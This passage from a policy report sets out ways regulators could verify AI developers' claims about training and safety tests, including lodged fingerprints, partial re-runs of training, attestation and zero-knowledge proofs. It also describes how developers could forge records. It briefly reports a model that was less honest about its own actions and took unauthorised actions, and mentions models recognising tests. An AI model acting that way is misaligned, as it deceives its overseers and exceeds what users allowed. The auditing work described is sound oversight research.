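An unfavourable result can be good evidence that a developer's tests are genuine. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions, and more often did things users had not authorised. OpenAI then cancelled the model's release. A company has little reason to invent a result that leads it to cancel a product. If a developer's files contain dozens of safety tests over several years and no failures, officials should ask whether the tests were hard enough.

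The distinction also affects punishment. California's good-faith defence is more likely to protect a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate, which is a judgement, than its claim to have completed a stage it cut short, which is a false statement of fact.

### Fingerprints lodged as the work proceeds

The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, but they may leave this evidence in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves some paperwork, but it also lets a dishonest company write any missing parts after the request arrives.

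A developer can rule this out by sending the regulator a fingerprint of each important file during training. The person responsible for the file would sign the fingerprint, and the regulator would return a dated receipt. In the EU, a qualified electronic time stamp could serve as the receipt, because the law presumes that its date and time are accurate. The files would stay with the developer until officials asked for them.

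| When the developer lodges fingerprints | Files covered | What it can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Data manifest, filter code and settings | Substitute a cleaner list of data |
| Every week during training | Newest checkpoint, job logs | Rewrite the history of the run |
| Before safety fine-tuning | Training examples, planned number of steps | Present a shortened stage as the original plan |
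| Before testing | List of tests, number of attempts, pass marks | Drop a failed test or lower a pass mark |
| After testing | Tested checkpoint, all transcripts, test report | Invent transcripts or name another checkpoint |
| At release | Weights, filters and system prompt in service | Claim that customers had a different version |

One fingerprint can cover a large set of documents. The developer fingerprints each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, then repeats this until only one fingerprint is left. Cryptographers call the result a Merkle tree. For a set of a billion documents, the developer can later prove that a document was included by producing it along with about 30 intermediate fingerprints, without showing the other documents. Officials can also choose which transcripts to read after the developer has committed to all of them, so the developer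 can't pick the sample itself.

The dates on the receipts can also reveal that an AI developer misdated its safety tests, as Ranbaxy did with its drug stability tests, because the developer would have no receipts for the weeks when it claimed to have run them.

A developer could submit a false log on the correct day. It could also submit fingerprints of two test plans and later reveal only the plan that suits it. The regulator should therefore number every fingerprint, require the developer to explain each one, and treat a lost file as it would a lost log.

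Developers could lodge these fingerprints at the safety reviews they already hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Mowshowitz's summary of the September guidelines lists approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and recorded dissents. If a developer lodged the fingerprint of each review on the day of the decision, it could not later remove the name of someone who had objected.

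The AI Act does not expressly require any of this. The AI Office could invite developers to lodge fingerprints voluntarily, or include this in the binding commitments it can accept from a developer whose model poses a systemic risk. Honest companies would have a reason to agree, because they could answer an accusation with records that provably predate it.

### From the tested checkpoint to the model in service

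The weights in service can have a different fingerprint from the checkpoint in the test report even if the developer was honest, because companies often convert weights to a less precise number format to run a model more cheaply. The conversion changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect the model's answers. Officials should ask for the conversion program, run it on the tested checkpoint, and see whether the result matches the weights in service. Conversion can weaken safeguards, so the developer should also repeat the most important tests on the converted version.

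Identical weights can behave differently in two products if the system prompts or filters differ. Within minutes, a developer can change the system prompt, which is the set of instructions and background information the model receives before a user's first message. Filters that block dangerous requests or answers are often separate programs, so a developer might run them during the tests and switch them off for a large customer that complained about delays. That customer would have a less safe product, even though the tests were genuine and the weights hadn't changed.

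The Code covers some of these changes. A Model Report must include the system prompt and describe how safeguards differ between versions. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. Further training, new tools and more computing time per answer can all be grounds for an update. However, the developer initially decides whether a change is material.

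A developer could evade reporting rules by making ten small changes to a model over a year, each too minor to report. The tenth version might differ greatly from the one that passed the tests. Officials should compare the current version with the last fully tested one, not only with the one it replaced. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid, and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding might apply only to one set of weights with certain filters switched on.

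The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. A developer could most easily fake this by testing the new model with less effort. To check, officials can run both models on the same benchmarks with the same settings, which takes little work because the benchmarks are lightweight.

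Internal models are harder to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's processes under Californian and EU law, applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Regulators might therefore see no test report for a model that writes much of a company's code but is never released to customers.

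For products on the market, officials can run the road test suggested by the Volkswagen case. Suppose the tested checkpoint, with its filters and system prompt, refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests, but the product refuses only 465 when officials send it the same requests through ordinary customer accounts. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so something has probably changed since the tests. Officials can't tell from the answers whether the developer altered the weights, a filter or the system prompt, but they can then ask for the files and check which no longer match the fingerprints the developer lodged at release.

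## Re-run part of the training from the developer's records

Fingerprints can show that a developer hasn't changed its files since lodging them, but not that the declared data and settings produced the declared weights. To check that, officials can repeat a small part of the training and see whether they get the same weights.

To have part of its training re-run, the developer has to hand over its training transcript: the data in the order the model saw it, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. Few developers would show all of this to a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that states re-run each other's training only inside a data centre that both sides trust, using a method that keeps the records secret. A domestic regulator doesn't need such a data centre because its staff have a legal duty of secrecy. They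 can use ordinary AI chips without special security features, and they can read the data as they re-run it, so they might notice a pirated book in it.

### The procedure

1. During training, the developer lodges fingerprints of its data list, code, settings and checkpoints.
2. Officials draw segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. Only then does the developer hand over the files for those segments, and officials compare them with the fingerprints.
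3. Officials load the checkpoint at the start of a segment. They also load the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight.
4. They run the declared code on the declared data, with the declared settings and seeds, for the declared number of steps.
5. They compare the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint and accept the segment if the difference is within a set tolerance.

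Officials have to read the code before they run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer could hide the expected weights in the data and submit "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with them. The re-run would then match perfectly without any training having taken place.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Even when a developer is honest, a re-run may not give identical weights, because computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

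*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in a number format that AI chips use. If a computer adds 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in one order and rounds the total to 16 bits, it gets 23.390625. If it adds them in another order, it gets 23.375.

An AI chip splits large sums among thousands of parallel processes, and small delays can change the order in which it combines their results. Different types of chip also divide the work differently. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models when they repeated training on one type of chip with suitable settings, but fundamentally different models when they used different types, even with the same software version, data order and seed.

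Officials therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a test that compares the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = |R − E| / (½ × (|R − S| + |E − S|))

S is the starting checkpoint, E is the developer's next checkpoint, and R is the result of the re-run. The bars mean the distance between two sets of weights, measured across all the weights together. If a model had a single weight that started at 1.000 and ended at 1.100, a re-run that gave 1.099 would have an error of about 1%.

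If honest re-runs typically have an error of 1%, a tolerance of 0.5% would lead officials to accuse honest developers. A tolerance of 3% would avoid this, but would also clear a developer whose undeclared data caused an error of 2%. Officials can measure the normal variation by repeating the same segment several times, as Choi and colleagues did. However, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can yet choose the best tolerance, because researchers lack a precise model of how this variation affects training.

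Longer segments need a higher tolerance because noise builds up with each step. The regulator should therefore decide how often the developer saves checkpoints. Fang and colleagues found that one published forgery worked only because its designers assumed the cheater could choose the interval. With 100 steps between checkpoints, the check accepted weights that were 10% off.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

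*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-running training steps partly to settle who owns a model. Suppose a developer and a thief both claim to have trained it. The developer can produce a log of the weights at regular intervals, the data used at each step, and the settings, while the thief has only the finished weights. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing log would take the thief at least as much computing as training the model, because reconstructing the steps backwards is at least as hard as training forwards.

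Other researchers soon reported a way to forge a log with less computing than that, and Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that needed far less computing still and worked more reliably. These exploited the tolerance, which lets small false updates pass as noise. Fang and colleagues also showed that a cheater could influence which steps were checked. The verifier in the original scheme saved time by re-running only the largest updates, so a forger could make sure that those were genuine. Choosing the steps at random prevents this. But Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved in 2024.

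Unlike the judge in the ownership dispute, a regulator can require the developer to lodge a fingerprint of each checkpoint during training. The thief invents a history for weights that are already finished, but a developer under this requirement would have to start forging before it knew what the finished weights would be. Fang and colleagues also consider commitments a promising defence.

A thief forges a training log to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding what data it used has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend much more on the forgery. Choi and colleagues therefore want a check that resists any forgery a developer could feasibly compute, however expensive.

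Re-running only randomly chosen segments can miss a large lie about compute. Suppose the developer in the opening case trained on 10.8 trillion tokens and declares 7.5 trillion. If it left data out evenly across the segments, each would contain 44% more training than declared, and almost any re-run would expose it. But the developer could instead cut one continuous block out of the transcript and join the two ends, so that only the segment containing the join would be false. With 10,000 segments in the transcript, 100 random draws would have a 1% chance of including that one.

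A join like this usually shows up as an unusually large change in the weights between two neighbouring checkpoints. Officials can measure this change for every segment with little computing, then re-run the segments where it is largest as well as the random sample. They should also check that the first weights are the random numbers the declared seed produces, and that the last checkpoint is the one the developer tested. Otherwise, the developer could leave out the beginning or end of the training without creating a join.

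### Data left out and data added

Choi and colleagues' approach, proof-of-training-data, includes a way to check every segment without repeating the training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. Officials can test whether the model's predictions improved more during the segment on a sample of the declared documents than on documents kept out of training. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there will be no such difference. If it joined two runs together, the model after the join will have no advantage in predicting documents from before it. With a sample of 1% of the documents, the tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

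Officials can use the same measurements to detect whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. They first find the level of improvement that 10% of the kept-out documents fall below. Documents the model trained on seldom fall below it. If 4% of the declared documents do, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the declared documents (4% divided by 10%). The true share could be much lower, so this result would justify a re-run but would not prove that the developer lied. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Choi and colleagues could distinguish segments with no missing data from segments with as little as 5% missing.

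Officials cannot find added data with the memory test, because they don't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues trained a model in 18 segments and secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one of them. The memory test did not detect the addition, but the weights changed more than usual in that segment and a re-run confirmed the mismatch. A developer could prevent the unusually large change by leaving out as much declared data as it added, but the memory test could then reveal the missing data and show officials which segment to re-run. A developer that added only a safety test's questions to a single segment would probably escape detection, because such a small change would not stand out and officials would be unlikely to pick that segment at random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions.

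The developer might also look for a different, harmless data set that would lead to the same checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that the developer calculate the random seed from the data. The developer would fingerprint every document, combine the fingerprints with a random number of its choice, and fingerprint the result. This seed would determine the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document would completely change the order, which would then no longer match what the model had memorized at each checkpoint. Developers that add data partway through can calculate a new seed for each batch. A regulator would have to require this before training begins.

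Choi and colleagues call their tests "an opening proposal" and tried them mainly on GPT-2 and on language models with up to a billion parameters. The memory effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker towards the end of training. They also warn that a developer might disguise a change by misreporting training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

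### Rounding logs and disputes

If a re-run could reproduce the weights exactly, officials would not need a tolerance for small differences. A single undeclared document in a re-run segment would normally change the fingerprint of the result, even if it barely changed the weights. Officials could no longer mistake a small addition for noise, but they could still miss it if they did not select its segment for a re-run.

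Srivastava and colleagues get exactly matching results on different types of chip by having the developer log how its chips rounded. The developer trains with more precise numbers than the finished model needs and rounds the results after each layer of the model. This removes most differences between chips, but not those close to a rounding boundary. For example, the developer's chip might calculate 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor's chip calculates 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

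The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody knew in advance which entries the auditor would need.

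Srivastava and colleagues left training across many chips to future work, but every frontier model is trained that way. The extra precision would also slow down a large developer's chips.

A dishonest developer could falsify its rounding log to steer the auditor towards a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this would achieve little, because the developer could choose only among models that the declared data and settings could have produced.

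The scheme is called "optimistic" because a customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training, and both sides fingerprint their checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, the two sides compare the fingerprints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they find the disputed segment after about 14 comparisons, and a judge repeats only that segment. A developer that refuses to supply a fingerprint fails the audit. A regulator could use the same procedure within a single segment to find the exact step where the developer's account goes wrong. A court's expert could check that step much more easily than a long training run.

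*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute even further. After the two sides find the first step where their results differ, they look for the first operation within that step where they differ, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

To find the step, both sides re-run the disputed part of the training with more frequent checkpoints. If they save N checkpoints at each stage, they repeat at most

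1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the training, which is about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. Arun and colleagues avoid rounding differences by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters this way took about 60% longer.

*TAO* (2025), a similar protocol, allows small differences in results and sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. Officials could then apply a strict limit to operations whose results vary little and a looser one to those that often give different results on different chips, even when run correctly.

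### Exact repetition at frontier scale

Some developers now want exact repetition for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says exact repetition helps engineers trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in a model's error. DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the report describes software that gives exactly repeatable results in pre-training, post-training and everyday use, with "minimal performance overhead". In one part of the backward pass, for example, many processors used to add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Each now keeps its own subtotal, and the program adds the subtotals in a fixed order.

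This is the developer's own account. Software that gives repeatable results on one type of chip may give different results on another, so officials would probably need the same hardware and software as DeepSeek. Making results repeatable may also slow training more elsewhere. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work in which fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on making AI systems reproducible, still calls exact repetition "a tractable engineering problem".

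*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that does the re-runs during training. It records a short summary of the weights before and after every update, and fingerprints of the data. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates on the developer's chips and adds the results to a signed record that outsiders can check with little computation. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the software would have a 95% chance of repeating at least one. In tests, it detected replaced, added and omitted data. With this software, training a model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

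The developer does not have to store thousands of checkpoints for this system, but it controls the computer that does the checking. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate the program that signs the record. A regulator might not want to rely on that assumption, and could ask for a few of the same updates to be repeated on other machines.

Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first practical one of its kind for language models with more than a billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times as large as the biggest model they tested, and Meta trained it on 16,384 chips, while they used two. Exact repetition seems possible at frontier scale for a developer that has built the software for it, but outside checks are much less proven. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that partial re-running for international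 agreements was one to five years away. A domestic regulator can start sooner because it can work without the secrecy measures those agreements would need, but for most developers it should expect to need a tolerance for differences between the original and the re-run.

### What 100 segments cost

Suppose a developer trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and divided the run into 10,000 equal segments. If officials draw 100 segments to re-run, they repeat 1% of the training, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. It costs about $560,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, compared with $56 million for the whole run.

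The storage needed depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. Arun and colleagues note that a common optimiser's state takes up twice as much space as the weights. If the developer stores each number in 32 bits, a full checkpoint of this model is about 4.9 terabytes.

| Segments in the run | Length of each on 16,384 chips | Share repeated in 100 draws | Price of the re-run | Storage for all checkpoints |
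|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 hours | 10% | $5.6 million | 4.9 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | 1% | $560,000 | 49 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 1 minute | 0.1% | $56,000 | 490 petabytes |

Frequent checkpoints reduce the computing needed for the re-run but make storage very expensive. The regulator can reduce the storage needed by drawing the segments during training. The developer would keep each checkpoint for a few hours and submit its fingerprint, and the regulator would then tell the developer whether to save or delete that segment. For 100 segments, the developer would have to store at most 200 checkpoints, or about one petabyte (a million gigabytes).

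Re-running 100 randomly drawn segments reliably catches only lies that affect many segments. For this model, Choi and colleagues' memory tests would cost about $730,000, slightly more than the re-run, but would cover every segment.

Safety fine-tuning is usually small enough to repeat in full. At the same prices, repeating all of Llama 3 405B's supervised fine-tuning would cost about $490,000. If a company had stopped its safety fine-tuning after a tenth of the examples, a full re-run would produce clearly different weights from the ones the company declared.

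Officials also need suitable hardware. If they use fewer chips than the developer did, the training program may divide the sums differently, which increases the noise. The developer's own cluster would be the closest match and could repeat the 100 segments in about 17 hours. But officials would have to load the files and supervise the work themselves, because the developer's staff could otherwise hand back the stored checkpoint and claim that the cluster had just produced it. The AI Office can request the transcript under Article 91, but the AI Act does not expressly require a developer to lend its cluster. Choi and colleagues note that a verifier may be unable to obtain the right machines if they are specialised or proprietary. If the regulator waits several years, the chips and software may also no longer be available.

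### Reinforcement learning and live tools

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model produces its own training data. Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. *Detent* (2026), which presents software for making the two agree exactly, explains that the generating program writes an answer one token at a time, while the training program processes the whole answer at once. The order in which a chip adds numbers can also depend on how many other requests it is handling. The two programs can therefore calculate different probabilities for the same token.

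Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so makes text generation less efficient. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the open-source projects SGLang and slime made reinforcement learning fully reproducible with a method that added about 34% overhead to text generation. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on repeatable text generation, reports that when a chip was handling 11 requests at once and one of them had to be repeatable, the chip's total output fell by 56%.

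Even with better arithmetic, officials cannot exactly repeat training in which the model used live tools. If a model searched the web during training in March, officials who repeat the search in September will get different results, and the model will write a different answer. The developer would have to save every reply the model received from its tools. Officials could then give the model the saved replies, check that it takes the same actions, and repeat the training on the recorded answers.

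But the developer could have invented the replies. Officials can compare some of them with records kept by whoever ran the tool, such as a search company's logs. Choi and colleagues' method of calculating the seed from the data doesn't work here, because the data doesn't exist when training starts. These problems will matter more if developers keep increasing the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning.

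### Work outside the transcript

A successful re-run gives officials good evidence of how many tokens the model processed in that segment. If enough segments pass, officials can estimate training compute from the architecture without taking the developer's word for the token count. But the transcript covers only the run that produced these weights. Officials could repeat every step without learning that some of the text came from an undeclared parent model, so they would still need compute accounting to look for such a model.

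## Judge whether trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof adds anything

A regulator that re-runs training needs the developer's files, suitable chips and people who can use both. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs could instead give it evidence that a computer can check in less than a second. This evidence often supports a narrower statement than the developer's claim, so officials have to check exactly which statement it supports.

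### What an attestation establishes

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a processor, produces an attestation in five steps:

1. When the TEE starts, the chip fingerprints its own firmware and the program it is about to run. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
2. The program fingerprints its input files as it reads them, then does its work.
3. It fingerprints the result.
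4. The chip signs all these fingerprints with a secret key that software cannot extract.
5. An official checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the program's fingerprint with that of a program she has already read and approved.

If everything matches, she knows that this program ran on a genuine chip, read these files and produced this result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the procedure to training. Its attestation ties the finished model to its architecture, training data and training settings. With small changes to the program, the same software can attest to a model's accuracy or to the proportion of women in a data set.

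The attestation doesn't show that the program was the right one. Suppose a company's program opens a file of 100,000 safety examples, trains on the first 10,000 and stops. The attestation would be genuine and would list the whole file as input. Only someone who read the program would notice that it skipped the other 90,000. Duddu and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. An attestation can confirm that a program for this method ran, but not that the program implements the method correctly.

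A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the input was genuine. Duddu and colleagues therefore add certificates from organisations that have examined the data. A regulator can demand the data and compare it with the fingerprint, so an attestation is more useful to it than to an outsider who has only the fingerprint. The starting weights are an input too. If the developer in the opening case had loaded a checkpoint it had already trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the attestation would cover only the 9 × 10^24 FLOP that followed. Officials should therefore check the starting weights against the declared seed, as they would in a re-run.

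An attestation also covers only the chips that produced it, so officials still need compute accounting to find a run on other machines. The developer owns the machines, and physical access weakens any attestation, so a regulator should back attestations with tamper-evident seals, visits where the law allows them, and penalties for tampering.

### Overheads and current chips

Producing the attestation adds almost no time to training. Duddu and colleagues trained an image model with 14.7 million parameters for almost 11 hours, and the fingerprints and signature added 1.4 seconds. Across the six models they trained, the added time was never more than 0.32% of training time. But they compared this with training inside a TEE, so the percentage leaves out any slowdown from the TEE itself. They also used an ordinary server processor, which took about 59 hours to train a text model with two million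 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200,000 times as large.

Large models need AI chips, and some of these, such as Nvidia's H100, now have a protected mode. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that such modes did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia has since advertised protected links between chips as a feature of that generation, Blackwell. For a frontier run, a regulator would need attestations from thousands of chips that together account for one model. This is much harder than the problem Duddu and colleagues solved, because their whole training program ran on a single machine.

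### Signed compute meters

A regulator has more use for trusted hardware in measuring compute continuously, which neither occasional visits nor re-runs can do. Utilisation is the least reliable number in a compute report, and the developer in the opening case could understate it to hide 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip counted its own operations and signed the count, officials would not need a utilisation figure. They would subtract each chip's first reading from its last and add up the differences. For the developer's 10,000 chips, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

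*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for such a meter. One puts about 10,000 security circuits on each chip, which together take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. Another, by Petrie and colleagues, encloses the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone opens the case, the device erases its signing key. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip.

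The cheapest design uses counters that H100s already have, which record operations, memory access and power. Engineers built them to find faults, and a dishonest operator could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nevertheless suggests adapting them for domestic regulation in the near term, where companies cooperate. The threat of a fine makes this more reasonable, since a developer that altered its counters would be forging a record. It would also have to make the false readings agree with its electricity use.

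No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 workshop of hardware and policy researchers, says a meter has to be adaptable because chips and networks differ so much between developers.

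Petrie and colleagues would let the devices combine their readings into one signed statement, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact total. A domestic regulator is entitled to the exact total, so such a statement would be of little use to it. A statement that nobody has trained a model above the threshold on a particular set of chips would be more useful, because it would rule out an undeclared run of that size on those chips. Officials could then match the chips' serial numbers against purchase records and concentrate on any chips missing from the set.

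Even with an accurate meter, officials would have to look at the training program's settings, because the meter counts every operation, including the recomputation that developers in the EU may deduct. They would also need the job records to tell which model the chips were working on.

### Tests on weights that officials do not hold

Trusted hardware can also help when officials want to test a model without taking a copy of it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how. A TEE starts up, creates an encryption key and attests to the key and its own software. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and scoring program. The TEE then runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions to the score.

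The European Commission can already ask for a model's weights and make the developer switch off logging during a test. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), neither side has to rely on the other to obey such rules. Officials never hold the weights, so no one can steal them from officials, and the developer never sees the test questions.

The same method helps officials check that customers get the model that passed. If the developer converts the weights to a less precise number format after testing, Schnabl and colleagues would run the conversion inside a TEE, which then attests that the new weights came from the old ones. When the model is deployed, another TEE loads only weights that match the published fingerprint and attaches an attestation to each answer. This would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

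Schnabl and colleagues tested their method on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using Amazon's TEEs, which at the time ran on ordinary processors. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an Nvidia chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without a TEE to the Nvidia chip. If testers needed 149 attempts at a dangerous task and each took 10,000 tokens, the test would last more than nine days instead of two hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that TEEs on AI chips could reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five.

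Their method releases only one overall score, which is too little for a regulator. An official who reads the transcripts might notice that the model has recognised the test, or that the scoring program counts a refusal as an inability. She should ask for a version that also gives her the transcripts.

Everyone involved has to trust the company that made the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But this gives a thief more targets, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights.

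### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof of training establishes that running a declared training program on certain data produced certain weights. The developer commits to the weights and the data, and the verifier learns nothing else about them. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of a signature, so no one has to trust a chip maker.

To build the proof, software turns each calculation in training into equations, and the developer proves that all of them hold. The verifier saves work by checking random combinations of equations. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, repeating the calculation takes 10^12 multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a column r of 10,000 random numbers and test whether

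A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

The test needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so an honest developer's C would fail. Existing proof systems avoid the problem by first converting the model to whole numbers, and therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this mismatch for proofs about a model's answers but reject it for proofs of training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips did.

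A proof of training has the same blind spots as an attestation, including any model that the developer trained elsewhere.

### From Kaizen to language models

In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, a system for proving the training of neural networks, and tested it on VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that each training iteration took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose methods. At that speed, a run of 100,000 iterations would take nearly three years to prove. The final proof stays the same size however long the run is, because Kaizen combines the proofs of single iterations into one. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, took tens of seconds to prove the forward and backward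 passes for a network with ten million parameters.

Researchers have since reached much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many weights were added. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than a fifth of a second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, published in 2026, took about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters.

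At 250 seconds per step, a company that had completed all 1,000 steps of its safety fine-tuning this way could prove it in about three days, while one that had stopped after 100 steps could not. But officials who can see the records can check this faster by repeating the fine-tuning.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove training by checking only the finished model. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses after the weights are fixed, the developer can't train the model on the test. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The name stands for "zero-knowledge proof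 of training" for large language models, but a developer could pass with weights trained on any data and with any amount of compute. Officials who receive such a proof should check exactly what it proves.

Chips with more memory solve some of the practical problems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which measured six proof systems, found that one proof of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80. It also found that which step is slowest depends on the proof system and the input length, so hardware that speeds up one operation may do little to speed up the whole proof.

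Proving all of a frontier model's pre-training with these methods is still far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a different design could bring the cost to the developer down to between 2% and 10% of the training budget. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. Their design works as follows:

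1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its training specification, data and starting weights. It then proves one training step on data that the auditor picks at random.
2. During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Devices on the network, preferably ones the auditor owns, fingerprint the traffic between servers.
3. The developer keeps the weights from the last 100 steps. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they take up about 81 terabytes.
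4. The auditor picks a step to challenge, and the developer repeats it to recover the intermediate values.
5. The developer proves that a random sample of these values matches the fingerprints and follows from the declared calculations.

Each proof can also carry a running total of the compute used. If the total passes a limit the developer declared in advance, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

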